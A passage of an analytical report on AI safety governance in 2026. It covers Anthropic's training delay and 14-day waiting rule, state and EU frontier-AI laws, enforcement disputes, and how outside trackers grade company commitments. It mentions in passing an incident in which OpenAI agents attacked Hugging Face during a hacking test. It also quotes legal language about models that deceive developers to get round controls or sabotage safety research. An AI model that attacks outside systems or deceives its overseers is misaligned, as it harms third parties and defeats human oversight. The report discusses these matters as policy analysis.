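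If a company can decline to renew an evaluator's access, the evaluator's position is somewhat like that of the safety staff at NASA's centres, who depended on the programmes they checked. Evaluators would be more secure if the company committed in advance to replacing any team that left, and if someone other than its management chose the replacement.

### What Amodei announced on 30 November

In his second essay, Amodei proposed a law that would require companies at or near the frontier to assess risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, accept testing and audits, host embedded evaluators, and wait before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. It would also let regulators block a model that reached a set level of ability without matching safeguards. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* points out that he gave no figures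 for those levels.

He then said Anthropic had already moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) notes that smaller research projects continued in the meantime. Anthropic used the time to move staff and to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. It had also delayed full internal use of one frontier model and paused general releases of new ones.

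Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race with such small leads. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay would use up about half of it. But the company had accepted a longer delay before the summer's incidents. It held back its Mythos model from February to June, and Amodei later estimated that this probably gave up much of a several-month lead.

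Anthropic also introduced a 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it can use the model for safety and security work but not for research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei recommended that the law require a longer period, 60 to 90 days at first, which is about four to six times as long, and that a government agency be able to extend it.

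Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, argues that a 14-day wait for each generation of Claude is far too short. He supposes that six more generations would bring AI to the point where Anthropic could no longer stop it. Even if all progress halted during each wait, the rule would delay that point by only 84 days (6 × 14).

The real gain could be much smaller, because researchers can carry on with the previous model. If the new model would let them work s times as fast as the old one, a wait of w days delays them by:

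w × (1 − 1/s)

| The new model speeds up research by | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (s = 1.2) | 2.3 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| 100% (s = 2) | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |

With a 20% speed-up, six 14-day waits would delay progress by only about two weeks in total. The delay from each wait grows with the size of the jump between models, which suits a rule meant to stop runaway self-improvement, but it never exceeds the length of the wait.

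The wait also gives people time to study a new model before it helps build the next one. But 14 days seems short for that, since testers reportedly needed two months to find some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities.

Tech Trenches objects that Amodei did not say whether anyone would check the 14 days or publish a log of how staff used the model. Anthropic also decides where safety research ends and capability research begins. Many projects serve both purposes. For example, a better way to find errors in a model's reasoning can make the model safer and more useful. Embedded evaluators could examine these decisions if they could see the records of what each model worked on.

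Amodei made a broader promise when he wrote that he thinks AI can be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". thezvi objects that Amodei didn't explain why he believes this or how he would find out he was wrong. The pause commitment that Anthropic dropped in February at least included conditions that outsiders could discuss.

### What is temporary and what has ended

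| Response | Type | End condition | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August training pause | Temporary | Two weeks | Over |
| OpenAI's hold on its largest run | Temporary | More evidence of alignment | Run restarted on 28 August |
| OpenAI's rewrite of its safety rules | Promised standing rule | None | No sign yet of a new framework |
| OpenAI's September pause | Temporary | Confidence in additional safeguards | Some frontier training resumed, the rest unclear |
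| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved | One-off | None | Unreleased, but its base model may have successors |
| OpenAI's frontier training without live internet access | Standing rule | None | In force |
| Anthropic's halted evaluations and training environments | Temporary | Several weeks for the environments | Unclear for the evaluations |
| Anthropic's transfer of about 150 engineers | One-off | None | Length unknown |
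| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | One-off | None | No binding mechanism |
| Embedded evaluators | Standing promise | None, though visits have fixed terms | Under way at Anthropic, first assessments announced at OpenAI |
| Anthropic's training delay | Temporary | Company satisfied with safety and security, January at the earliest | In force |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Standing rule on trial | None | Newly adopted |
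| Anthropic's pause in general releases | Temporary | Better detection of misuse | In force |

None of Anthropic's measures appears in the latest known version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it issued before the companies disclosed the incidents. OpenAI set out its new training practices in a separate statement, *Managing frontier AI risk*. Both companies can therefore reverse these changes without amending a published framework.

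The temporary measures had mixed results. OpenAI's August hold ended within weeks, but its later training was under new restrictions. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before Amodei announced the pause in general releases. *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes that both companies kept releasing frontier models after September and said they had meant to slow down, not to stop.

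### Why the companies tightened

A real change in risk explains much of the tightening. METR's estimate supports Amodei's claim that AI is speeding up its own development, and the incidents revealed behaviour that developers had failed to notice or contain. OpenAI tied its August and September pauses to specific events. The link to incidents is less direct at Anthropic, because Amodei denied that any safety incident prompted the training delay. But he had written in September that every frontier company should act as if the attack on Hugging Face had happened to it, so an incident at one company may have tightened practice at another.

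Anthropic had also begun to change its position before July. In a June essay, Amodei wrote that transparency laws, export controls and similar measures were "not enough", citing the hacking abilities of Mythos Preview. The essay and the long delay to Mythos suggest that the company would have taken some further steps even without the summer's incidents. By the earlier calculation, the incidents should be credited only with what they added.

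Public and political pressure rose at the same time. The staff letter and the resignations came before the September promises, California sued OpenAI, and Democrats were due to take control of Congress in January 2027. A company that expects new law has reason to adopt a practice early and propose it as the model. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that rules for a few rich companies would let those companies write the rules and shut others out, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He objects to Amodei's motives and the likely effect on competition, but a rule that suits large companies could still reduce danger. Such pressure can also fade, as it did for NASA, unless Congress turns it into law first.

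Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November, which raised $81 billion, could have weakened or strengthened its safety commitments, since investors may want faster releases or may value a reputation for care. Tech Trenches found that Anthropic had disclosed a delay in its prospectus of 26 October, saying it had "recently" chosen to postpone pretraining "for more than a month". Anthropic listed the delay among the risks to investors and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. It therefore made the decision before the listing, but presented it as an example of leadership only afterwards.

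The prospectus makes it more likely that the delay was real, because false statements to investors carry legal risk. It doesn't establish the original start date, which only Anthropic knew. The share price is poor evidence of what investors thought of the delay. Anthropic's shares rose roughly 5% to 8% during the day of the essay, but index funds had to buy them that day because MSCI was adding the company to its global indexes. A delay that threatens a quarter's revenue would be a better test, since this one postponed a model that customers weren't yet expecting. Scripps News quotes Amodei as saying that the setbacks in launching models had already led to "costly delays".

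Rivals also matched each other's commitments to some extent. Altman matched the promise on evaluators the day Amodei made it, and OpenAI published its own call for limits on superintelligence on 30 November, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, thezvi suggested that Anthropic was in a position to respond by releasing no new Opus or Mythos model until the end of the year, unless a rival caught up. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 six weeks later.

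Google didn't slow its releases in the same way. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Anthropic therefore deserves some credit for being willing to slow down alone, particularly since its June pledge to slow down applied only if every rival did the same. But it recommended 60 to 90 days and adopted only 14, which suggests that competition still limits what it will do alone.

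Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a shared standards body by early 2027, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Of everything that followed the incidents, this plan most resembles the agencies in Higgs's account, because the body would have its own staff and a reason to continue after concern about the incidents fades. NASA's safety office had both too, so much will depend on who pays for the new body and whether its members can ignore it.

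## What law adds to a voluntary commitment

A shared standards body can write rules for its members, but it cannot fine a company that ignores them. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have each turned parts of the companies' safety policies into legal duties. The three state laws let developers choose their own safeguards, so they do more to keep developers honest about their policies than to preserve the policies themselves.

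### Fixing a safeguard, or holding a company to its own policy

A law can name a safeguard and require every company to have it, as seat belt laws do for car makers. A company that dislikes the rule has to persuade the legislature to change it. A law can instead require a company to write its own safety policy, publish it, follow it and explain any changes. The company then chooses the rules, and the government penalises it only for breaking them or lying about them.

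A good argument for the second approach is that researchers still disagree about which safeguards work, and a statute that named particular ones in 2023 might already be out of date. Its drawback is that a company can escape a rule by rewriting it.

New York's legislature first tried to limit conduct directly. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, passed in June 2025, barred large developers from releasing a frontier model if that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December but objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she had already agreed changes with the legislature, and she signed them on 27 March 2026. These changes weakened the Act before any company had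 to comply with it. The new text closely follows California's law and drops the ban. It also cuts the maximum penalties from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains.

### The four texts compared

The table draws on the legal texts: AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), and the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The EU penalty comes from the AI Act, the binding law behind the code.

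| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Developers of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, if their revenue exceeded $500 million the year before | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | The same as California | Signatories whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" |
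| What they must publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | The same | The same, plus a redacted yearly audit report | Summaries where necessary (the AI Office, the EU regulator, gets the full documents) |
| How they may weaken a framework | By their own decision | By their own decision | By their own decision | By their own decision, but it must stay "at least state-of-the-art" |
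| Notice of a change | New text and a justification within 30 days, if the change is material | The same | The same | Unredacted text to the AI Office within five business days, with a changelog giving reasons |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
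| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with the framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | The Act's duties from 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

New York's law goes a little further than California's. In New York, a framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, while California requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" it. A new office in New York's financial regulator can also add reporting requirements without new legislation.

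Illinois is the first state to require a yearly independent audit, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer and must see unredacted documents. The auditor reports whether the company has "substantially complied" with the framework the company itself wrote. An auditor would therefore have caught Anthropic's late round of tests, but would have had no reason to object to the longer testing interval that followed.

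The EU code comes closest to keeping a safeguard in place. A signatory must define and justify the level of risk it considers acceptable, then use that level to decide whether to proceed. If a model's risk isn't acceptable, the company must add protections and assess the model again. After releasing a model, it must also review its framework at least once a year, and the review must cover any failures to follow the framework.

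One careless company can't lower the "state of the art" standard alone, but if all the leading developers dropped the same safeguard, each could argue that the state of the art no longer included it. The code makes a similar exception explicit for security, where a developer need not protect a model from theft if anyone can already download a more capable one. California is stricter about such comparisons. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes dangerous information that is already public, but still covers information whose only other source is another company's AI model.

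The code is also the only one of the four texts that deals with resources. Signatories must give "appropriate resources" to the people responsible for managing risk, though the code sets no figure for staff or computing power.

The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that signing the code is voluntary and that a company can show in other ways that it complies with the AI Act. The Act applies whether or not a company signs, and signing doesn't prove that it complies. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, while Meta refused. xAI signed only the safety chapter, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

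### Removing a safeguard under SB 53

Suppose a large developer's framework promises that every model it releases will have a filter that blocks help with biological weapons. On 1 March, its managers delete that promise and switch off the filter.

The developer must first decide whether the change is material, a word that SB 53 doesn't define. Deleting a filter against biological weapons is almost certainly material. Narrowing a definition in a footnote, as Anthropic did to exclude more insiders from its security standard, would be more open to dispute.

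If the change is material, the developer has until 31 March to publish the new framework and a justification on its website. It doesn't need to warn anyone beforehand, invite comments or get an official's approval. The statute also sets no standard for the justification, so even a poor reason, such as "Our competitors do not use this filter", would satisfy the rule if it were true.

SB 53 doesn't stop a developer from removing a safety commitment from its framework. The framework must still describe how the developer applies measures against catastrophic risk, so the developer couldn't leave the subject out, but it could describe a weaker measure.

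Whether the company owes a penalty depends more on the order of events than on the size of the change. If the managers switched off the filter on 1 March but didn't amend the framework until 20 March, the company would have broken its own framework for 19 days and could owe a penalty. If they amended the framework first, the company would probably owe nothing. The statute is unclear on whether a new rule takes effect before the company publishes it, which could matter for a model released during the 30 days.

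Other duties would make the removal harder to hide. When a developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report that includes the steps it took under its framework. Once it has removed the filter, it can't tell customers that the filter is still running. Employees who work on the most serious risks may tell the Attorney General about a specific and substantial danger, even if the company has broken no rule, and the company may not punish them for doing so.

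A developer that had also signed the EU code would have to send its revised framework to the AI Office within five business days of confirming it. It would also have to show that the framework was still state-of-the-art and that the remaining risk was acceptable. The Commission could ask for information or, in a serious case, a recall of the model.

### A reason to promise less

Under SB 53, a developer faces a penalty for breaking a promise but only has to give a justification for withdrawing one. The justification adds a little to W in the earlier withdrawal condition. A developer that finds a promise burdensome therefore has a reason to delete it openly instead of quietly ignoring it. This helps outsiders somewhat, because they can read a deletion but may never discover a breach.

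The law also gives the developer a reason to promise less in its framework. Suppose one company promises to test its models every three months and another promises to test them "regularly". If both go three months and three days between tests, only the first has clearly broken its framework. The more exact promise is more useful to the public but carries more legal risk.

SB 53's $1 million penalty is probably too small to drive this choice alone. It is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company the law covers, and a company with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in that much in about ten and a half minutes. The maximum EU fine for the larger company would be $1.5 billion. SB 53 doesn't specify how to count violations, so penalties could add up. But a large developer may care more about a public finding that it broke its commitments.

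Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the law's requirements and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy that could go further than the law or differ from it. The company can therefore set ambitious goals in the voluntary policy without risking a penalty if it misses them. It would probably publish fewer such goals if each one were a legal duty.

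The disadvantage is that the best-known promises may not be the binding ones. SB 53 had been in force for almost two months when Anthropic removed its pause commitment from its voluntary policy. If the law covers only the compliance framework, it didn't require Anthropic to justify the change to the state, though Anthropic published its reasons anyway. The law couldn't have prevented the change even if it also covered the voluntary policy.

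Anthropic's voluntary policy may not be entirely separate from its obligations under SB 53. The law defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for dealing with catastrophic risk, and the voluntary policy arguably fits that definition. The law also prohibits materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever the developer makes them. If Anthropic falsely claimed to have followed its voluntary policy, it could break the law even though the policy isn't binding. No court has ruled on either question.

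### Enforcement so far

The first public allegation under SB 53 came about six weeks after the law took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated High for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of releasing it without the safeguards the framework requires at that level to keep a model from deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research.

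OpenAI replied that the safeguards apply only when a model has both High hacking ability and long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, the company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the new model's safety report. OpenAI believed the model lacked long-range autonomy, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this and relied on substitute tests.

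The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for autonomous work, and that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, didn't find the text ambiguous.

OpenAI's good faith might not protect it, because SB 53 excuses a misleading statement that was reasonable and made in good faith but has no such exception for a company that fails to follow its framework. A court would therefore have to decide what the framework required. If it accepted OpenAI's reading, other companies would learn that loose wording can protect them. The clarification also raises the question of whether a company materially modifies its framework when it changes the meaning of a requirement in a safety report.

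California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no outcome is known. The Midas Project can't take the case to court itself, since only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little of developers.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face seeks penalties, an injunction and an order to remove the danger. SB 53, which was written for AI, provides only for penalties when a developer breaks its framework, so the state must be relying on older laws for part of its case. Those laws may give a court more power over a developer's conduct than SB 53 does.

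SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report the attack. Most of its definitions of a "critical safety incident" require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, none of which is known to have occurred. The remaining definition covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. It excludes deception during a test designed to provoke such behaviour. OpenAI's agents were in a test of hacking ability, so lawyers could disagree about whether that exclusion applies.

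As of early December 2026, New York's and Illinois's laws had not taken effect. The European Commission had held its enforcement powers for four months and had announced no fines under the rules for general-purpose models.

### The conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

The attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained more specific promises from OpenAI than any of the state laws require. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, so both officials had authority over its charitable assets. In October 2025 they allowed it, on several conditions, to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose.

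The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control over the company's board. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can demand further safeguards or halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings. OpenAI must also notify the attorneys general before making significant changes to its governance.

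These conditions could stop a dangerous release, while SB 53 mainly ensures that the public hears about a change in the rules. Advance notice also lets an official object before a change happens. However, the conditions don't require the committee to use its power at any set level of danger, and they set no minimum for safety staff. When OpenAI made the agreement, most directors sat on both boards, which limits how independent the Foundation can be. The public explanations for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra came from the company's managers, so it isn't clear what part the committee played in that decision, the strictest of 2026.

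### The White House accord and the chemical industry

President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, so it is a voluntary pledge like those of 2023 and 2024. A company that lied about having an auditor might still break California's rule on misleading statements.

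Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied a similar arrangement in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). After a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the American chemical industry's main trade association created a programme called Responsible Care. Members had to adopt its codes on pollution, safety and other subjects, but the association did not use outside inspectors or expel companies that fell short.

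King and Lenox used data on the toxic emissions that American plants must report to the government. They weighted each chemical by how poisonous it is and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and industry. They tested whether members' plants improved faster than those of other chemical companies.

King and Lenox found no evidence that the programme sped up improvement, and members improved more slowly than non-members. They concluded that some companies had probably joined to improve their reputation without doing the work, and that such programmes are hard to sustain without explicit penalties.

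Companies chose whether to join Responsible Care, so members' slower progress might partly reflect the kind of company that joined. The study also measured only pollution, although the programme had other aims. Its result is still a warning about the accord, which also gives members a good reputation and has no penalty for those who do nothing. An auditor would help if its findings were public. SB 53 adds the penalty that Responsible Care lacked, but each AI developer writes its own safety rules instead of following codes written by an industry association, as chemical companies had to.

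### How federal law could raise or lower the floor

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the three state laws together set a de facto national standard, because the same developers operate in all three states. Congress could replace that standard with a federal one, and SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law pre-empts (overrides) it.

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. On 11 December President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order can't cancel a state law by itself. Agencies would have to persuade a court, or Congress would have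 to pass a statute.

A federal law that replaced the state rules with only the accord's promises would reduce what the law requires of developers, who would no longer have to justify weakening their frameworks. The law that Amodei proposed in November would require more of them, because a regulator could block a company's model even if the company changed its own policy. Congress could also set minimum requirements and let states demand more.

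Illinois lets developers comply with its Act by following any equivalent federal rules, but only if those rules include independent audits at least about as strict as its own. California and New York allow this substitution only for incident reports.

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but Fortune (2026) reports that in August 2026 it called for the law to go further. One expert told the magazine that this might help prevent a catastrophe but could also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors. If lawmakers kept the $500 million revenue threshold, though, a stronger law would burden OpenAI and its largest rivals but exempt most start-ups.

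## How outsiders track commitments, and how far the measurements can be trusted

Transparency laws make developers publish more, but someone still has to check whether they kept their promises. For voluntary promises, nonprofit groups and academics do most of the checking, relying largely on public documents. Their methods differ enough that the same company can do well under one and badly under another.

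### Comparing versions of a document

The simplest way to track commitments is to save each version of a policy and mark what changed. The Midas Project, the watchdog group that accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, keeps a public log of changes to AI companies' policies. METR's *Common Elements* compares different companies' frameworks at a single point in time, so readers can see which frameworks share a provision.

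Anyone who has both texts can check such a comparison without the company's cooperation. But it doesn't show whether the company changed what it does. The public text can also lag behind the one in use. Anthropic gave its staff a new policy on reporting violations in February 2026 and posted it publicly on 24 March.

Someone also has to judge whether each change strengthens or weakens the policy. Suppose two people separately code the 28 changes Anthropic made after its first version as weaker, stronger, neutral or unclear, and agree on 21 of them, or 75%. Some of that agreement would be luck. If each coder labels 40% of the changes "weaker" and 20% each of the other three, they would agree by chance 28% of the time (0.4² + 3 × 0.2²). A common measure called Cohen's kappa removes the luck:

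kappa = (0.75 − 0.28) ÷ (1 − 0.28) ≈ 0.65

The coders would have reached about two-thirds of the possible agreement beyond chance. A tracker run by one person has no such figure, so readers don't know how much its results depend on that person's judgment.

Small trackers can also go out of date. Zach Stein-Perlman runs two well-known ones, AI Lab Watch and AI Safety Claims. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), he last updated both in September 2025, five months before Anthropic dropped its pause commitment.

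### Scoring companies against a pledge

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) turned the eight White House commitments into a detailed scoring guide and applied it to what 16 companies had publicly disclosed about their behaviour. The 16 were the original fifteen signatories and Apple, which joined in 2024. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting unreleased model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero.

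A zero here means that the researchers found no public evidence of protection. Companies have good security reasons to keep such details private, so a company that scores zero may still protect its weights. The Future of Life Institute had the same problem and left weight protection out of its index. A company that averages 60% on seven commitments and discloses nothing on the eighth gets 52.5% if the missing disclosure counts as zero (7 × 60 ÷ 8), but 60% if the scorer leaves that commitment out.

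The companies had also made slightly different promises. For the first seven, the model-specific commitments covered only models more powerful than the industry's frontier. For the eight that joined in September 2023, the White House changed this to models more powerful than the company's own best. A company well behind its rivals could therefore be committed to safety-testing a new model under the second version but not the first, so equal scores don't always mean that two companies kept their commitments equally well.

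Trackers of the Seoul commitments can start by checking whether each signatory published a safety framework by February 2025, which is relatively easy. The French developer Mistral and the Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) both signed, but neither had published one by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. That is a clear breach, even though the commitments are voluntary.

Outsiders can score a yes-or-no criterion consistently, but it is also easy for developers to meet. xAI's February 2025 draft covered only models the company wasn't yet developing, and it would still count in a tracker that records only whether a document exists.

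### Scoring the quality of a framework

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies risk management, scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from established practice in industries where failures can kill people. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it decides who is responsible. By these criteria, a good framework states how much risk is acceptable, turns that into a measurable warning level, and pairs that level with a measurable standard that the safeguards must meet.

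Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice from all twelve frameworks would reach 52%. So the best-scoring company could gain 17 points by copying others, while the remaining 48 points would require practices that no company had adopted.

Companies get credit under the criteria for precise commitments, but a precise commitment can still constrain a company very little. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. xAI counts misuse as catastrophic if it causes more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. xAI's threshold is far lower but may constrain it less, because its framework also allows the company to release a model when it expects the benefits to outweigh a risk that a test has identified, and doesn't say who decides.

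### Grading by a panel of experts

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, publishes the best-known ranking about twice a year. It says it wants its grades to make companies' safety practices comparable and create "reputational pressure", so the ranking is an attempt to influence companies as well as measure them.

The Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), governance and accountability, and information sharing. The Institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public sources and a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then graded each company from A to F in the areas they knew best, and each decided how much weight to give the indicators.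 The Institute averaged the reviewers' grades in each area, then averaged the six area grades with equal weight.

The table compares the results with those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), from the previous December. Scores run from 0 to 4.3.

| Company | Overall, Dec 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Safety frameworks, Dec 2025 | Safety frameworks, July 2026 | Answered the 2026 survey |
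|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B− | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) | C+ | C | Yes |
| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C− | Yes |
| Z.ai | D (1.12) | D− (0.88) | D− | D− | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.98) | D− (0.87) | F | D− | No |
| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | D+ | D | No |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) | F | F | No |
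| Mistral | Not covered | F (0.33) | Not covered | F | No |

Small differences in score mean little. OpenAI's letter grade dropped because its score fell by 0.03, and one passage of the 2026 edition still gives it a C+. If four reviewers grade an area, replacing one with someone who marks a full letter lower reduces a company's average in that area by 0.25 and its overall score by about 0.04 (0.25 ÷ 6), even if the company has done nothing differently. The Institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the reviewers disagreed.

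xAI's and DeepSeek's grades each fell by more than half a point, which is harder to attribute to chance. But the four companies that didn't answer the survey also have the four lowest grades. Careless companies may be less willing to answer questions, or not answering may itself lower the grade, since reviewers then have less evidence and completing the survey is one of the 37 indicators. xAI answered in an earlier edition but not in this one, so part of its fall may reflect what it stopped disclosing. The Institute acknowledges that it has difficulty telling poor transparency from poor practice, and that it must assume companies' official reports are truthful.

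Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the Institute has long pressed for aggressive action against catastrophic risk, and that several reviewers share its concerns. Another indicator records whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the Institute, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe. So two of the ten indicators for information sharing concern cooperation or agreement with the Institute, which runs the Index. This is a reason to rely more on the evidence the Institute publishes than on the final letter grades, though the grades may still be right and the reviewers could give those two indicators little weight.

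Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies that publish their model weights, whose customers can add the safety controls they need. That could explain a low mark for protections that users can remove, but not why Mistral lacks the safety framework it had promised to publish.

The Index also treats companies under different legal systems alike in some respects. Chinese developers make fewer voluntary promises, partly because they expect the state to set the rules, so the Institute gave its reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation but let them decide how much allowance to make.

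### Did four companies give up a promise to stop?

The finding that drew the most attention was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally". "Unilaterally" suggests that each company had promised to pause even if its rivals did not. The companies' texts support the claim that all four weakened their promises, but the old promises were less firm than "unilaterally" implies.

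| Company | Earlier promise | Later text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023: pause if safeguards fall behind, except in an extreme emergency. From October 2024, also excepted if a rival passes a threshold without equivalent safeguards | February 2026: no general duty to pause, but delays in certain competitive conditions | Weakened, though the promise already depended partly on rivals |
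| OpenAI | December 2023: release only models rated Medium or below after safeguards, and develop further only those rated High or below | April 2025: sufficient safeguards before releasing High models, and a halt to development at Critical until it has specified safeguards. It may adjust requirements if a rival is careless | Weakened by the exception for rivals, but not removed |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024: put deployment or development on hold, or adopt additional protocols | February 2025: a response "may involve" a hold. September 2025: no such wording | Removed |
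| Meta | 2025: stop development at Critical, do not release at High | April 2026: develop or deploy with mitigations | Removed |

The Institute's evidence sheet quotes Anthropic's 2023 policy and its 2026 rewrite but omits the version in between. A reader would think the company first made its promise depend on its rivals in 2026, but that exception dates from October 2024. "Unilaterally" is still fair in one sense, because Anthropic made its promise without waiting for others to do the same.

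The comparison for OpenAI is looser because the evidence sheet compares a 2023 rule about releasing models with a 2025 rule about developing them. The 2023 rating also accounted for safeguards, so OpenAI could already have released a highly capable model if its protections reduced the remaining risk to Medium. The clearest weakening is the new exception that applies when rivals are careless.

The Institute's quotation leaves out part of Google DeepMind's original sentence, which offered an alternative to stopping, such as more precise early-warning tests. The company had therefore promised not to let a model go ahead without appropriate protections, but not that it would always stop. Even so, over successive versions the company softened and then dropped the reference to a hold.

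Meta's change is the simplest to establish, because it replaced one instruction with another at the same threshold.

Only Anthropic and Meta made their changes after the December 2025 edition. OpenAI had changed its text in April 2025 and Google DeepMind by September, so the July headlines are misleading if read as news of four companies retreating together in the first half of 2026. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) said the companies had "quietly backed away" from some safety protocols. "Quietly" is a poor description of Anthropic's change, because the company published a long defence of its decision.

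The grades barely reflect the retreat. Reviewers urged Anthropic to reverse its decision on pausing, and one thought the decision had undermined safety frameworks everywhere. Yet Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B−, and Meta's rose from D+ to C−. Anthropic's grade for existential safety, the area where the evidence sheet describes the change, also rose, from D to D+.

The reviewers were judging each framework as a whole, and both companies had added detail on other subjects, such as outside review at Anthropic and loss of control at Meta. No indicator measures the pause commitment by itself. Readers therefore can't tell from a company's grade whether it has kept a particular promise, even when the grade is a fair summary of everything else.

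### When a company grades itself

A developer knows far more about its own conduct than any outside tracker does. Anthropic assesses itself in its Risk Reports and its Frontier Safety Roadmap.

On 2 April 2026, 37 days after publishing its Roadmap, Anthropic declared the first two goals achieved. It had launched a set of ambitious research projects, which it called "moonshots", and finished an internal report on how long it keeps users' data. Both goals were for activities rather than results, so Anthropic could truthfully declare them achieved even if the projects failed and nobody acted on the report. It then replaced the first goal with more detailed ones for the projects under way, from which readers should learn more.

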